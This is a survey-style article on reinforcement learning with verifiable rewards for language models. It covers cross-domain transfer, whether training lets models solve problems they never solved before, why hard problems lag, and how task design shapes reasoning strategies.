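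### Agents that write code

The models in these experiments are small, and most of their tasks take a single answer. In its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi reports that training a much larger model, with 309 billion parameters, as a programming agent in about 120,000 environments also improved its results on other agent tasks, mathematics, programming and general reasoning.

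This is plausible, because an agent that repairs software has to read carefully, form a plan and respond to errors. But Xiaomi shows the gains only as curves and doesn't compare them with a run that used the same amount of computation on, for example, mathematics. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether training on programming improves other tasks more than other training would.

Xiaomi didn't rely on this transfer for its finished model either. It writes that improving one skill can make others worse, so it trained separate specialists in areas such as search, programming and mathematics, then trained one model to learn from all of them. On the 2025 AIME, that model scored 89.3% before learning from the specialists and 94.1% afterward, while the best specialist scored 93.9%.

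### Is pre-training the explanation?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that models improve easily at mathematics, programming and science because the base model saw a lot of all three in pre-training. Reinforcement learning in any domain can then bring out knowledge the model already has. Logic puzzles and program simulation are rarer in pre-training, so the model has to learn more from the new problems.

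The strongest support comes from Yin and colleagues' chat experiment. The copy trained on chat prompts never received a reward for matching a known answer, but it reached 79.2% on MATH-500, compared with 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics. Most of the gains in mathematics and programming appeared with only 1,000 prompts. So little practice, much of it on unrelated questions, seems unlikely to have taught that much new mathematics. However, the reward model may have given higher scores to correct reasoning, so the training signal may still have been related to mathematics. On the harder AIME problems, the copy trained on mathematics scored slightly higher, 14.3% to 11.7%.

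Training a model by imitation can make it worse at mathematics, though. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the same base model's MATH-500 score fell from 71.6% to 46.2% after training to imitate 5,000 chat conversations, and to 65.8% after training to imitate 5,000 mathematics solutions. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a similar difference between imitation and reinforcement learning in models trained to find counterexamples, such as the number 2 for the claim that every prime is odd. Averaged over four training runs, Qwen3-4B improved on four general mathematics benchmarks, and the improvement came from the reinforcement stage rather than the imitation stage before it.

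If pre-training matters, the same reinforcement learning should affect different families of models differently. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models of similar size on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%, which is within the likely measurement error. This is consistent with an effect of pre-training, but the two models also differ in many other ways. The result also shows that findings from Qwen models, which most of these experiments use, may not apply to other models.

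Yang, Liu and colleagues use pre-training to explain a different pattern. They argue that a model already knows so much mathematics and programming that further practice only sharpens those skills and does little for other domains. Both ideas can be true, since training on other subjects might easily improve a model's skill in one subject, even if training on that subject does little for the rest. But if heavy pre-training can explain both patterns, researchers need to measure it separately, and none of these studies did.

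Differences in difficulty could instead explain why some tests improved less than others. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the tests that improved least also had the lowest starting scores. Within mathematics, the AIME likewise started lower and improved less than MATH-500, even though both cover a subject that is common in pre-training. Unfamiliar answer formats may also limit gains on logic puzzles. Researchers could separate these causes by pre-training small models on different amounts of logic, as Zhu and colleagues did with stories. They could then train each model on mathematics and test it on equally difficult logic problems in a familiar format.

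## Can training reach problems the model never solves?

Sometimes it can. Ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. But in several experiments, trained models solved problems that the original model had failed many times, in one case more than a thousand times. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as new ability, partly because they allow different numbers of attempts and partly because repeated failure doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem.

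### Sharpening or expansion?

The dispute began in 2025, when Yue and colleagues gave base models and their RLVR-trained versions many attempts at the same problems. The trained models were more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt (pass@1), but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew, and often overtook them. This happened with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters from several families, with several training algorithms, and in mathematics, programming and questions about images. As Zhai and colleagues summarise the argument, RLVR only shifts probability among solutions the base model can already produce, an effect researchers call sharpening.

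Smaller checks have given similar results. *What Broke & Why* reports that its base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had missed, so a longer run was cancelled. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's default answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. However, GSM8K is easy, so few of its problems were likely to be out of reach for a model that specialises in mathematics.

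Other work from 2025 found that training added problems to the set a model can solve. Nvidia's ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, and periodically replaced the reference copy used in the KL penalty, which lets a model move further from where it started. The ProRL paper reports that the trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it was given. *What Broke & Why* didn't test this recipe, so its cancelled run is not evidence against ProRL.

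Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. They first taught it what individual text functions do, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another. For example, if f reverses a word and g adds an x to the end, g(f(cat)) is "tacx". The model learned to solve combinations it hadn't practised, including longer chains than any in training. Training it to predict the text of solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect.

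These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different kinds of problems. A base model has usually been trained on a lot of school mathematics, so sampling it many times will turn up most of the solutions it can produce. It has not had the same practice with chains of made-up functions.

### What repeated failure proves

Saying that a model "cannot solve" a problem may mean that the model failed k times, that its chance of success is exactly zero, or that it lacks the necessary ability. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

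The easiest test of whether a model never solves a problem is whether it fails k attempts in a row, but this is also the weakest test. A model with a pass rate of 2% will fail 32 attempts in a row about 52% of the time. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) sets a stricter standard, with 41 problems that no model in a group of open models with up to 8 billion parameters solved in 1,024 attempts. Even then, a model with a pass rate of 0.3% would fail all 1,024 attempts about 5% of the time.

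A limit on answer length can also make a problem look impossible. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) looks at 160 training problems that a model hadn't solved in the first 30 steps of a run. The base model solved 24% of them when it had 64 attempts at each, and 44% when it could write up to about 16,000 tokens. For the same reason, *POPE* (2026) lets attempts run to 32,000 tokens before labeling a problem as hard.

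Lists of newly solved problems tend to overstate how reliably a model solves them, because the problems are chosen for the model's successes, some of which are lucky. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) selected eight problems that a base model and an RL-trained model had both failed 16 times, but that a third model had solved at least once. The third model was right in 9.4% of its initial attempts at these problems, but in only 3.6% when it was given 256 attempts at each.

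A language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so its chance of writing any given solution is almost never exactly zero. Developers often set the software to discard the least likely tokens, which makes some solutions impossible, but changing that setting would make them possible again. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition puts every problem with a finite answer inside the boundary before training starts, so no training could expand it. In practice, Zhai and colleagues count the problems a model solves within 64 attempts.

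A correct answer doesn't prove ability either. An AIME question has only 1,000 possible answers, so a model that picked one at random each time would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Some of the correct answers that a base model reaches only after many attempts may therefore be guesses. Critics of Yue and colleagues' conclusion propose counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and they report that RLVR does extend what models can solve.

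### Reach widens, then stops or shrinks

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model, far larger than most in this debate. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase, and argue that both sides of the dispute were right about different parts of a run.

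They also argue that the first phase only unlocks what the model learned in pre-training, and that RLVR cannot supply a concept that pre-training left out. None of their experiments tests this directly. The larger of their two models reached 89.1% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one, with 104 billion parameters, reached 71.7% after 5,200. This fits the idea that the base model sets the limit, but a larger model may also learn faster.

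Some of the early rise in pass@1024 may come from learning to finish an answer in the right form, because Tang and colleagues rewarded correct formatting as much as a correct answer. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) shows the same pattern more clearly in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained with PPO on Countdown number puzzles. A program can list every solution to these puzzles, so Zhou and Li could also measure what share of the solutions the model found in 320 attempts. All figures are percentages.

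| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 41.6 | 18.9 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| 75 | 12.9 | 54.3 | 28.3 |
| 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

Fewer than 3% of the untrained model's answers had a valid format, so better formatting probably explains much of the improvement up to step 50. After that, the model became far more reliable on a single attempt but solved fewer problems overall.

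Whether training appears to expand what the model can solve in this run therefore depends on the starting point. Training raised pass@256 by 15.7 points when measured from step 0, but lowered it by 21.1 points when measured from step 50, when the model had learned the format. The same problem affects any comparison with a base model that often fails to give a readable answer.

Ring-Zero's pass@1024 curve flattened but didn't fall. Tang and colleagues switched to harder problems partway through training and updated the reference model every 400 steps. Either change might have helped keep the model's range wide, but they didn't isolate the effect of either on pass@1024.

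### Solutions the model no longer starts

Zhou and Li also investigated why solutions went missing. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation, which they call the entrance. For example, 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 both make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, and both have the entrance "4 ×". A model might lose these solutions because it no longer starts with "4 ×", or because it starts that way and then makes mistakes.

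To find out, they supplied the first number and operation and let the model continue. For entrances that the trained model seldom used, this help raised its rate of reaching a valid solution by that route from 1.8% to 21.2%. The step-50 model's rate with the same help was only 11.3%. Training had made the model less likely to start these solutions but better at finishing them.

A model can therefore fail a problem hundreds of times while having most of the skill it needs. But the researchers helped the model substantially by supplying only openings that lead to a solution, and choosing a good opening is a large part of solving a puzzle with four numbers. Even with this help, the model failed in almost four-fifths of attempts.

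Zhou and Li recovered some of the lost range by blending the later layers of the final network with those from step 50. This raised the share of solutions found by 37% in relative terms, without lowering pass@1. On longer mathematics problems, mistakes after the opening mattered more, but the choice of opening was still the main obstacle.

### When a useful step looks like a bad one

With an outcome reward, training makes a step more likely if taking it raises the chance of final success. One measure of this is the task-advantage ratio, the chance of success after taking the step divided by the chance without it. Training favours steps with a ratio above 1.

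Under this rule, training can discourage a step that the right method needs. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, and the right method is to write an equation and then solve it. The model writes the equation in 10% of attempts, but it is bad at solving equations, so only 5% of those attempts reach the right answer. In the other 90% of attempts it guesses, and is right 25% of the time. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, so training discourages writing the equation, even though a model that had learned both steps would be right every time.

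The model can still get better at solving equations, but only in the attempts where it writes one. Let p be the chance that it writes the equation, q the chance that it then solves it, and g the chance that a guess is right. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the average push on each step, measured as a change in its log-odds, is proportional to:

writing the equation: p(1 − p)(q − g) = 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.05 − 0.25) = −0.018

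solving it: p × q(1 − q) = 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ +0.005

At first, the model therefore learns to avoid the equation almost four times as fast as it learns to solve it. As p shrinks, it also gets less practice at solving equations. Training starts to reinforce the first step only once the model solves more than 25% of the equations it writes, and by then it may hardly ever write one.

Changing the task can fix this. If the question asks for a number from 0 to 999 instead of offering four options, a guess succeeds about 0.1% of the time, so the ratio rises to 50 and training favours the equation from the start. Alternatively, the model can practise solving equations separately until q is above 25%.

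Zhou and Li describe a similar process in Countdown. If an opening does worse than average early in training, the model tries it less often and has fewer chances to learn how to make it work.

### Why hard problems get left behind

An average score can rise while the hardest problems stay unsolved. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) grouped the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME by how well Olmo 3 7B did on them before RLVR. The model failed the hard questions in all 32 attempts, and its average pass rate was 3.8% on the medium questions and 22.7% on the easy ones. After training, its pass rate on the easy questions was dramatically higher, but it still failed most of the hard ones in all 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

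This is partly because models trained with GRPO learn most from problems they solve about half the time. *What Outcome RL Buys* measures how much a problem's solve rate had risen when the model next attempted it. Problems the model had solved one to six times out of eight gained 16 to 18 percentage points, while those at the extremes gained only 2 to 5.

This pattern depends on which problems are used for training and how the algorithm weights them. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training on hard problems raised pass@k, while training on easy ones lowered it. But long training on hard problems made the model lose its ability to solve easy ones, which reduced pass@1. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) varied how strongly each problem counts in the update. With GRPO's usual weights, easier problems improved more than hard ones. With two other weightings, hard problems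 improved at least as much as easier ones.

A model could also learn to solve hard problems by practising others. The evidence on this is mixed:

- In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, an agent trained to repair software improved from 44% to 77% on tasks it had never seen, and from 44% to 74% on those it had trained on.
- In *What Outcome RL Buys*, practice on 60 hard mathematics problems raised the solve rate on those problems from 10% to 28%, but the rate on 293 other hard problems didn't change.

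The starting pass rates may explain the difference. The agent could already do almost half of the software tasks, so it mainly needed to become more reliable, and reliability is useful on every task. A rarely solved mathematics problem may need an idea that the model wouldn't learn from the other problems.

### How rare is too rare?

A model can learn from rare successes if training produces enough of them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) measures how many it needs, using small models trained from scratch on a puzzle game. The game tests whether a player will abandon a strong expectation when the evidence goes against it. A training run had a 50% chance of teaching this behaviour when it was long enough to produce about 35 groups with at least one success.

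That threshold may not apply to other tasks, but it gives a rough idea of how much sampling hard problems require. With 8 rollouts per group, a model with a pass rate of 1% would need about 450 groups to produce 35 with at least one success. At 0.1%, it would need about 4,400. In the puzzle game, some behaviour that never appeared with the original budget did appear when the researchers allowed four to eight times as much training, so an apparent limit on a model's ability can be due to too little training.

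Models can also improve suddenly during long training runs. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming problems that a model could not solve at first but learned abruptly after hundreds or even thousands of steps. If training had stopped before then, the model would have seemed unable to learn them. The paper recommends starting with denser rewards, which give credit for partial progress, and reusing earlier successes in later updates. It also warns that a large mixed dataset makes sudden improvement less likely, because the model returns to each hard problem too rarely.

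### The edge of competence

The most promising training problems seem to be slightly beyond what a model can reliably do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this with a model of about 100 million parameters that they pre-trained themselves, so they knew what its training data contained. According to *The RL Training Recipe*, a newsletter article, they wrote synthetic word problems and controlled the difficulty through the number of arithmetic operations. Some problems were within the range covered in pre-training. Others were just beyond it, where the model still had some success within 128 attempts, and a third group was even harder.

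Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 when the training problems were at the edge of what the model could solve, but not when they were much easier or much harder. This result agrees with the advice to train on problems with an intermediate pass rate, and extends it from how quickly the model improves to what it can solve at all.

A model can also progress from problems at the edge of its ability to ones it previously had almost no chance of solving. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) tested a model on 80 problems that it hadn't trained on, at five levels of difficulty. Before reinforcement learning, the model almost never solved the hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it reliably solved them within 16 attempts. A copy trained to imitate correct attempts improved quickly and then stopped, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning kept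 improving until the end of the run. This is some of the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve, though it comes from a controlled task with only 16 problems at each level.

### Getting the first success

If a model never solves a problem on its own, developers can give it more attempts or some help. Noukhovitch proposes a training method called Never Give Up for problems where progress lags because of the Matthew effect, and tried it on mathematics and programming. Repeated attempts can take a lot of compute, since a model with a pass rate of 0.1% needs 1,000 attempts on average for each success. Developers can use less compute by putting part of a solution in the prompt during training, so that the model only has to complete it.

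Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a stronger model as a teacher. They first gave the student model up to 256 attempts at each problem and recorded when it first succeeded. They then chose 20 problems, ten that the student had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it hadn't solved within 256. The teacher wrote solutions, and the student learned to imitate them before training with ordinary GRPO. The researchers did this three times, retesting the student at the start of each round because the range of problems it could solve had changed.

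Across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, the method raised pass@256 on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that a small amount of teaching combined with GRPO can extend what a model solves in 256 attempts, but the teacher's solutions may have introduced any new methods, so the result isn't evidence that reinforcement learning discovers them by itself.

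Training on a teacher's solutions doesn't always help with other problems, either. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, it raised the solve rate on the problems those solutions covered from 12% to 59%, but didn't raise it on similar problems. Cai and colleagues' results are more encouraging because they measured gains on separate tests. They also chose teaching examples near the limit of what the student could solve and asked the teacher to explore several approaches and check its work, which may have helped the student generalize.

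*Ring-Zero* contains another sign that a model's own trial and error can leave it well short of its ability. The smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, scored 71.2% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning. The same base model scored 86.2% when Tang and colleagues instead trained it to imitate solutions from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

### Agents that need several searches

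Agents might gain more than models that answer in a single turn, because an agent can learn to use information it didn't have at the start. Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 1,000 steps on 200 questions that require two searches. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt.

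| Task | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Gained and lost by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On the last kind of question, the base model and the model trained by reinforcement learning did about equally well with one attempt. The gap grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do, specifically on tasks where each search depends on the one before.

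The numbers are too small to support all of that. Neither version was trained in mathematics for this experiment, yet three math problems were gained and three lost, which shows how much the results can change by chance. If a question were equally likely to be gained or lost, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. Combining both kinds of search question gives 10 gained and 2 lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so some expansion at 64 attempts is likely. But the gains were identical for the two kinds of question, so there is little sign that training affects dependent searches differently.

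The comparison with imitation is more convincing. On questions with dependent searches, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the model trained by imitation never solved, while the imitation model solved only one that the other never did. Both trained on the same 200 questions, so the difference must come from how they learned.

Zhai and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made the agent favour search strategies the base model already used, and mainly improved how it combined the results. This resembles sharpening, although it let the agent answer new questions. If each step becomes slightly more reliable, a whole chain of steps can go from almost never working to working once in 64 attempts, without the agent learning any entirely new step.

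## Which problem-solving strategies does the choice of tasks favour?

Training tends to strengthen whichever strategy earns rewards most reliably on the training problems, so tasks that are hard to solve by guessing push a model toward working out the answers. But a model may abandon that strategy when the problems change. In one controlled experiment, a model that usually reasoned step by step on familiar problems often went back to trying candidate answers on harder ones. Training it on some extra tasks with only one correct answer largely prevented this.

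### Working backwards through a function

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a model the Python code of a function f and an output y, and asked for several different inputs x with f(x) = y. The inputs and outputs are strings of digits. The functions are many-to-one, which means that different inputs can produce the same output. (The design reverses the experiments on combining text functions, in which a model predicts outputs.)

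Suppose f replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 2413. The first digit of the input must be 2 or 7, the second 4 or 9, the third 1 or 6, and the fourth 3 or 8. Any combination of these works, so 2413 and 7413 are both correct. Pang and Wang use "derivation" for this strategy of working out the input from the output. The alternative is enumeration, in which the model writes down a whole string, checks it, and tries another if it fails.

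Two of the ten digits work in each position, so a random guess at a four-digit input succeeds 16 times in 10,000 (0.2⁴). At eight digits, it succeeds about 2.6 times in a million. Going from four digits to eight therefore makes a guess 625 times less likely to succeed, but only doubles the work of deriving the input.

Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 18 such functions, using outputs of 4 to 6 digits and asking for two inputs each time. They then tested it on functions it hadn't seen. The familiar test kept the same format, and four others made the task harder:

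- **More answers:** the model must find three to six inputs.
- **Longer outputs:** the output has 6 to 10 digits.
- **Both:** the output is longer and the model must find more inputs.
- **Length change:** the input and output have different lengths, which never happened in training.

### Derivation gives way to guessing

On the familiar test, the trained model used derivation in 85% of its responses and scored about 90%. It still scored above 80% when it had to find more answers. On the other three tests, it used derivation less than half the time. Its score fell to 6% with length-changing functions. In most failures, it kept trying digits until it reached the token limit.

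One length-changing function replaces the first digit with the remainder when the sum of the first and last digits is divided by 5. It replaces each middle digit with its own remainder after division by 5 and drops the last digit. For the output 424331344, one correct input is 4243313440, which can be found by copying the output and adding a 0 at the end, because a digit below 5 is its own remainder. Only 5,120 of the 10 billion possible inputs work, so a random guess has about a one in two million chance of being correct.

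The verifier runs the function on every submitted input, and extra wrong inputs lower the score. The model had not found a way around the verifier, such as listing cases instead of finding a rule.

Pang and Wang then trained another copy on an equal mix of the original tasks and one-to-one functions, each of which has only one correct input. One such function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0. The added tasks are less like the tests, which ask for several answers, and aren't clearly harder. Yet the mixed training nearly doubled the use of derivation on length-changing functions and raised the score about fourfold. The result held in three runs with different random seeds and training samples.

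| Run | Score, many-to-one only | Score, mixed | Derivation, many-to-one only | Derivation, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6.0 | 25.2 | 48.0 | 91.6 |
| Second | 5.7 | 21.6 | 46.0 | 95.1 |
| Third | 4.1 | 18.3 | 50.8 | 93.2 |

Greater variety doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When Pang and Wang instead added many-to-one functions to match the number in the mix, the model did no better. Mixed training also gave better results when they repeated the comparison with a different set of many-to-one functions.

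These results all come from one base model, chosen because the task was at the edge of its ability. Two other models were unsuitable for studying how a strategy develops: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the familiar test after training, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% within 20 steps. Because the results come from a single model selected this way, they don't show how common the failure is.

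### Information per step

Pang and Wang explain these results by how much each step narrows the search. Finding one of M correct candidates among N takes log₂(N/M) bits of information, where each bit halves the ratio of candidates to correct ones. For the remainder function at length 4, that is log₂(10,000/16) ≈ 9.3 bits. Deriving one digit cuts its options from ten to two, which provides about 2.3 bits, so four such steps are enough. A wrong guess rules out one string in 10,000 and provides about 0.00014 bits.

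This suggests why single-answer tasks help. Suppose the model can fit 400 random guesses into one response. On the four-digit remainder problem, it has a 47% chance of finding at least one correct input, so enumeration will often earn some reward. On a one-to-one problem of the same length, the chance is about 4%. Derivation takes about four steps on both problems, so its advantage over enumeration is much larger on the one-to-one problem.

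The reward never depends on the steps, but Pang and Wang prove that training can still favour the useful ones. Let p be the model's chance of eventually succeeding from a given point in its response. The credit for writing the next token is:

advantage of a token = p after the token − p before it

Suppose each token is credited with the change it makes in the chance of success. A line of reasoning that raises that chance from 30% to 50% then receives a total credit of 0.2. GRPO instead gives every token in a response the same advantage, but averaged over many responses, its update points in the same direction as one that uses these credits. This is because useful steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, while the effects of irrelevant steps cancel out.

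The proof assumes that each token fully determines the next state, that the reward is 0 or 1 and comes only at the end, and that groups are large. It also leaves out the limit on how much one update can change a response's probability. The experiment used groups of 16 and gave partial credit, so it doesn't match the proof's assumptions exactly.

A more important limitation is that p depends on what the model can already do, so training can still discourage a good strategy that the model carries out badly. The proof also shows only which steps training reinforces, not which strategy the model will choose for an unfamiliar kind of function.

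Two further experiments support the general idea. In one, Pang and Wang cut the maximum response length from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, leaving less room for guesses. In the other, they restricted the digits, for example by saying that the first digit cannot be 1, 3, 4 or 7. In the remainder example, this rules out 7 and leaves only 2. Both changes increased the use of derivation on the harder tests, but the equal mix still had the best scores overall.

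Another experiment applied a version of the idea to Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. With ordinary training, the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model rose to 24% and then fell below 10%. When half the puzzles had to be solved in at most two moves more than the shortest solution, the success rate rose to about 30%. The experiment didn't identify the model's strategies, so it shows only that a stricter task can make training more stable.

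### A good strategy can still fail

Even the mixed model, which used derivation 92% of the time, scored only 25% on length-changing functions, so choosing derivation is far from enough to solve them.

The change in strategy can't explain most of the improvement either. The original model used derivation in 48% of its responses to these problems and scored 6% overall. Even if all its correct answers came from derivation, only 12.5% of those responses would have been correct. At that success rate, using derivation 92% of the time would raise the overall score to about 11.5%, less than half the mixed model's score. Unless derivation was easier on the problems where the original model guessed, the mixed training must also have made the model better at derivation.

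Pang and Wang found a similar limit when they changed the proportions. The model trained on three one-to-one tasks for every many-to-one task used derivation most often, but the model trained on an equal mix was more accurate. On 128 problems where models trained on different mixes disagreed, the model with the most one-to-one training made execution errors on 32.8%, compared with 24.2% for the equal-mix model. The model with the most one-to-one training also sometimes gave too few answers, probably because it had less practice at finding several.

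In one of these problems, the function adds each input digit to a running total, keeps only the total's last digit, and outputs the last digit of that number's square. The target output was 119641. The model started working out the totals correctly, then wrote that it would find the rest "similarly" and gave 102864 and 926844. Both produce the first three digits of the target but get the fourth wrong. A correct answer is 102189.

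The mixed training also seemed to help with mathematics, but the evidence is thin. Across six benchmarks, the average score was 35.1% before training, 35.9% after many-to-one training and 39.8% after mixed training. Most of the mixed model's lead came from three small tests, where it gave seven more correct answers in total. Many-to-one training alone produced the largest gain on MATH-500, and Pang and Wang found that this model was often better at long calculations.

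### Causal questions and long sums

A similar change of method appears in probability problems. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, gave models a network of ten yes-or-no variables, with tables showing how each depends on the variables that directly affect it. They asked three kinds of question, which a simple example about rain and wet grass can illustrate:

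- **Association:** The grass is wet. How likely is it that it rained?
- **Intervention:** Somebody wets the grass with a hose. How likely is it that it rained? (The hose provides no evidence about the weather.)
- **Counterfactual:** The grass is wet. How likely is it that it would have been wet without the rain?

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on each kind of question. For comparison, they used supervised fine-tuning to teach other copies to answer without any reasoning. The table shows the percentage of new questions of the same kind that each copy answered correctly.

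| Question | 3B, RLVR | 3B, supervised | 7B, RLVR | 7B, supervised | 32B, RLVR | 32B, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 50.0 | 56.4 | 90.4 | 58.2 | 97.4 | 69.8 |
| Association | 26.3 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 40.4 | 78.0 | 48.0 |
| Counterfactual | 7.0 | 10.7 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 16.4 | 18.1 |

RLVR had a clear advantage on intervention and association questions with the two larger models, but not with the smallest model or on counterfactual questions. In the larger models, it also generally transferred better between kinds of question.

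Much of RLVR's advantage comes from letting the model reason. Before any training, the 32B model answered 89.4% of intervention questions correctly when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69.8% after it was trained to answer directly. Lu and colleagues therefore trained the 7B model to imitate its own correct reasoning. This raised its intervention score to 75.8%, closing more than half the gap with RLVR, but its association score stayed at 40.4%, no better than answering directly.

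RLVR also changed how the larger models organised their calculations. Suppose A affects B, B affects C, and C affects D, and the question is how likely D is. The brute-force method sums over every combination of A, B and C, which gives 8 terms that each multiply four probabilities. The incremental method uses the probability of A to find that of B, then C, then D, which takes 6 products of two numbers. For a chain of ten variables, the brute-force sum has 512 terms, while the incremental method needs 18 products.

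On the most complex association questions, the 7B model used the incremental method in 11% of responses before RLVR and 68% afterwards. Its use of brute force fell from 63% to 1%. Lu and colleagues suggest that training discouraged long sums because they offer more chances to make a mistake.

The 3B model, by contrast, usually tried to do the sums before training but rarely succeeded. After training, it stated an answer without calculating in more than 90% of its responses to the most complex questions, and four times as much training made little difference. Guessing works better than calculating for a model that almost always calculates wrongly, so the same task can favour different strategies in different models.

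The standard method for answering the counterfactual questions is to copy the network, using one copy for what happened and the other for what would have happened. Lu and colleagues found no attempt to do this in the responses they read, before or after training, and describing the method in the prompt hardly changed the scores.

### Habits the model starts with

If training can only reinforce what a model tries, the strategies it uses at the start should matter. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with Countdown number puzzles. They looked for four habits:

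- **Verification:** checking a result.
- **Backtracking:** giving up on an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting:** breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- **Backward chaining:** starting from the target. To make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a model might notice that 32 is 8 × 4 and then look for a way to make 8 from the other numbers (30 − 25 + 3).

Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B both started with low scores, but the same training took Qwen to about 60% and Llama only to about 30%. Qwen had used all four habits more often from the start. Gandhi and colleagues then briefly trained Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Llama did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples filled with meaningless placeholder text didn't help, so the improvement didn't come simply from writing more.

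Extra pre-training also worked. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that showed these habits and had another model rewrite them as questions with worked answers. Llama caught up with Qwen after training on this material, but improved little after training on similar pages without the habits.

When Llama's examples had included all four habits, reinforcement learning then led it to use verification and backtracking more, and subgoals and backward chaining less. But when the examples had combined backtracking with only subgoals or only backward chaining, Llama kept using the habit paired with backtracking. Less useful habits seem to disappear when a better one is available.

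Gandhi and colleagues expect the favoured strategies to depend on the task. Countdown suits trial and error because there are at most 3,888 ways to combine four numbers in three steps, whereas an eight-digit string has 100 million possibilities. This difference may be why checking and backtracking did well in Countdown, while enumeration did badly on Pang and Wang's longer problems.

Search-like reasoning is common outside Countdown too. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) reports that rewards for final answers lead many models to try tentative approaches, revise their steps and correct themselves. This is compatible with Pang and Wang's results, since a model can derive most of an answer and still backtrack.

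### Asking for a different strategy

Another option is to keep the same tasks and prompt the model to vary its approach. In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) found that a model's attempts at a problem usually concentrate on one strategy, even when that strategy keeps failing and the model could use another.

Grouping a model's attempts by similarities in its internal activity produced seven candidate strategies. The model reliably adopted five of them when a short instruction described the strategy, and only those five were kept. Instructions of the same length that named no strategy had almost no effect.

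The training method first makes 12 attempts at each problem: two without an instruction and two with each of the five instructions. It then makes an average of ten more, choosing the instructions most likely to produce a mixture of successes and failures. When an attempt with an instruction succeeds, the update also makes that solution more likely without the instruction, so the model doesn't later need to be told which strategy to use.

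Cui and colleagues tested this on problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 16 times before training. Their method solved 26% of them, compared with 17% for GRPO with the same number of attempts and 19% for a version with randomly chosen guidance. For 73% of the newly solved problems, the first success used a strategy other than the one the original model favoured. The method's advantage on mathematics tests was smaller, with an average score of 36.9% compared with 34.6% for GRPO.

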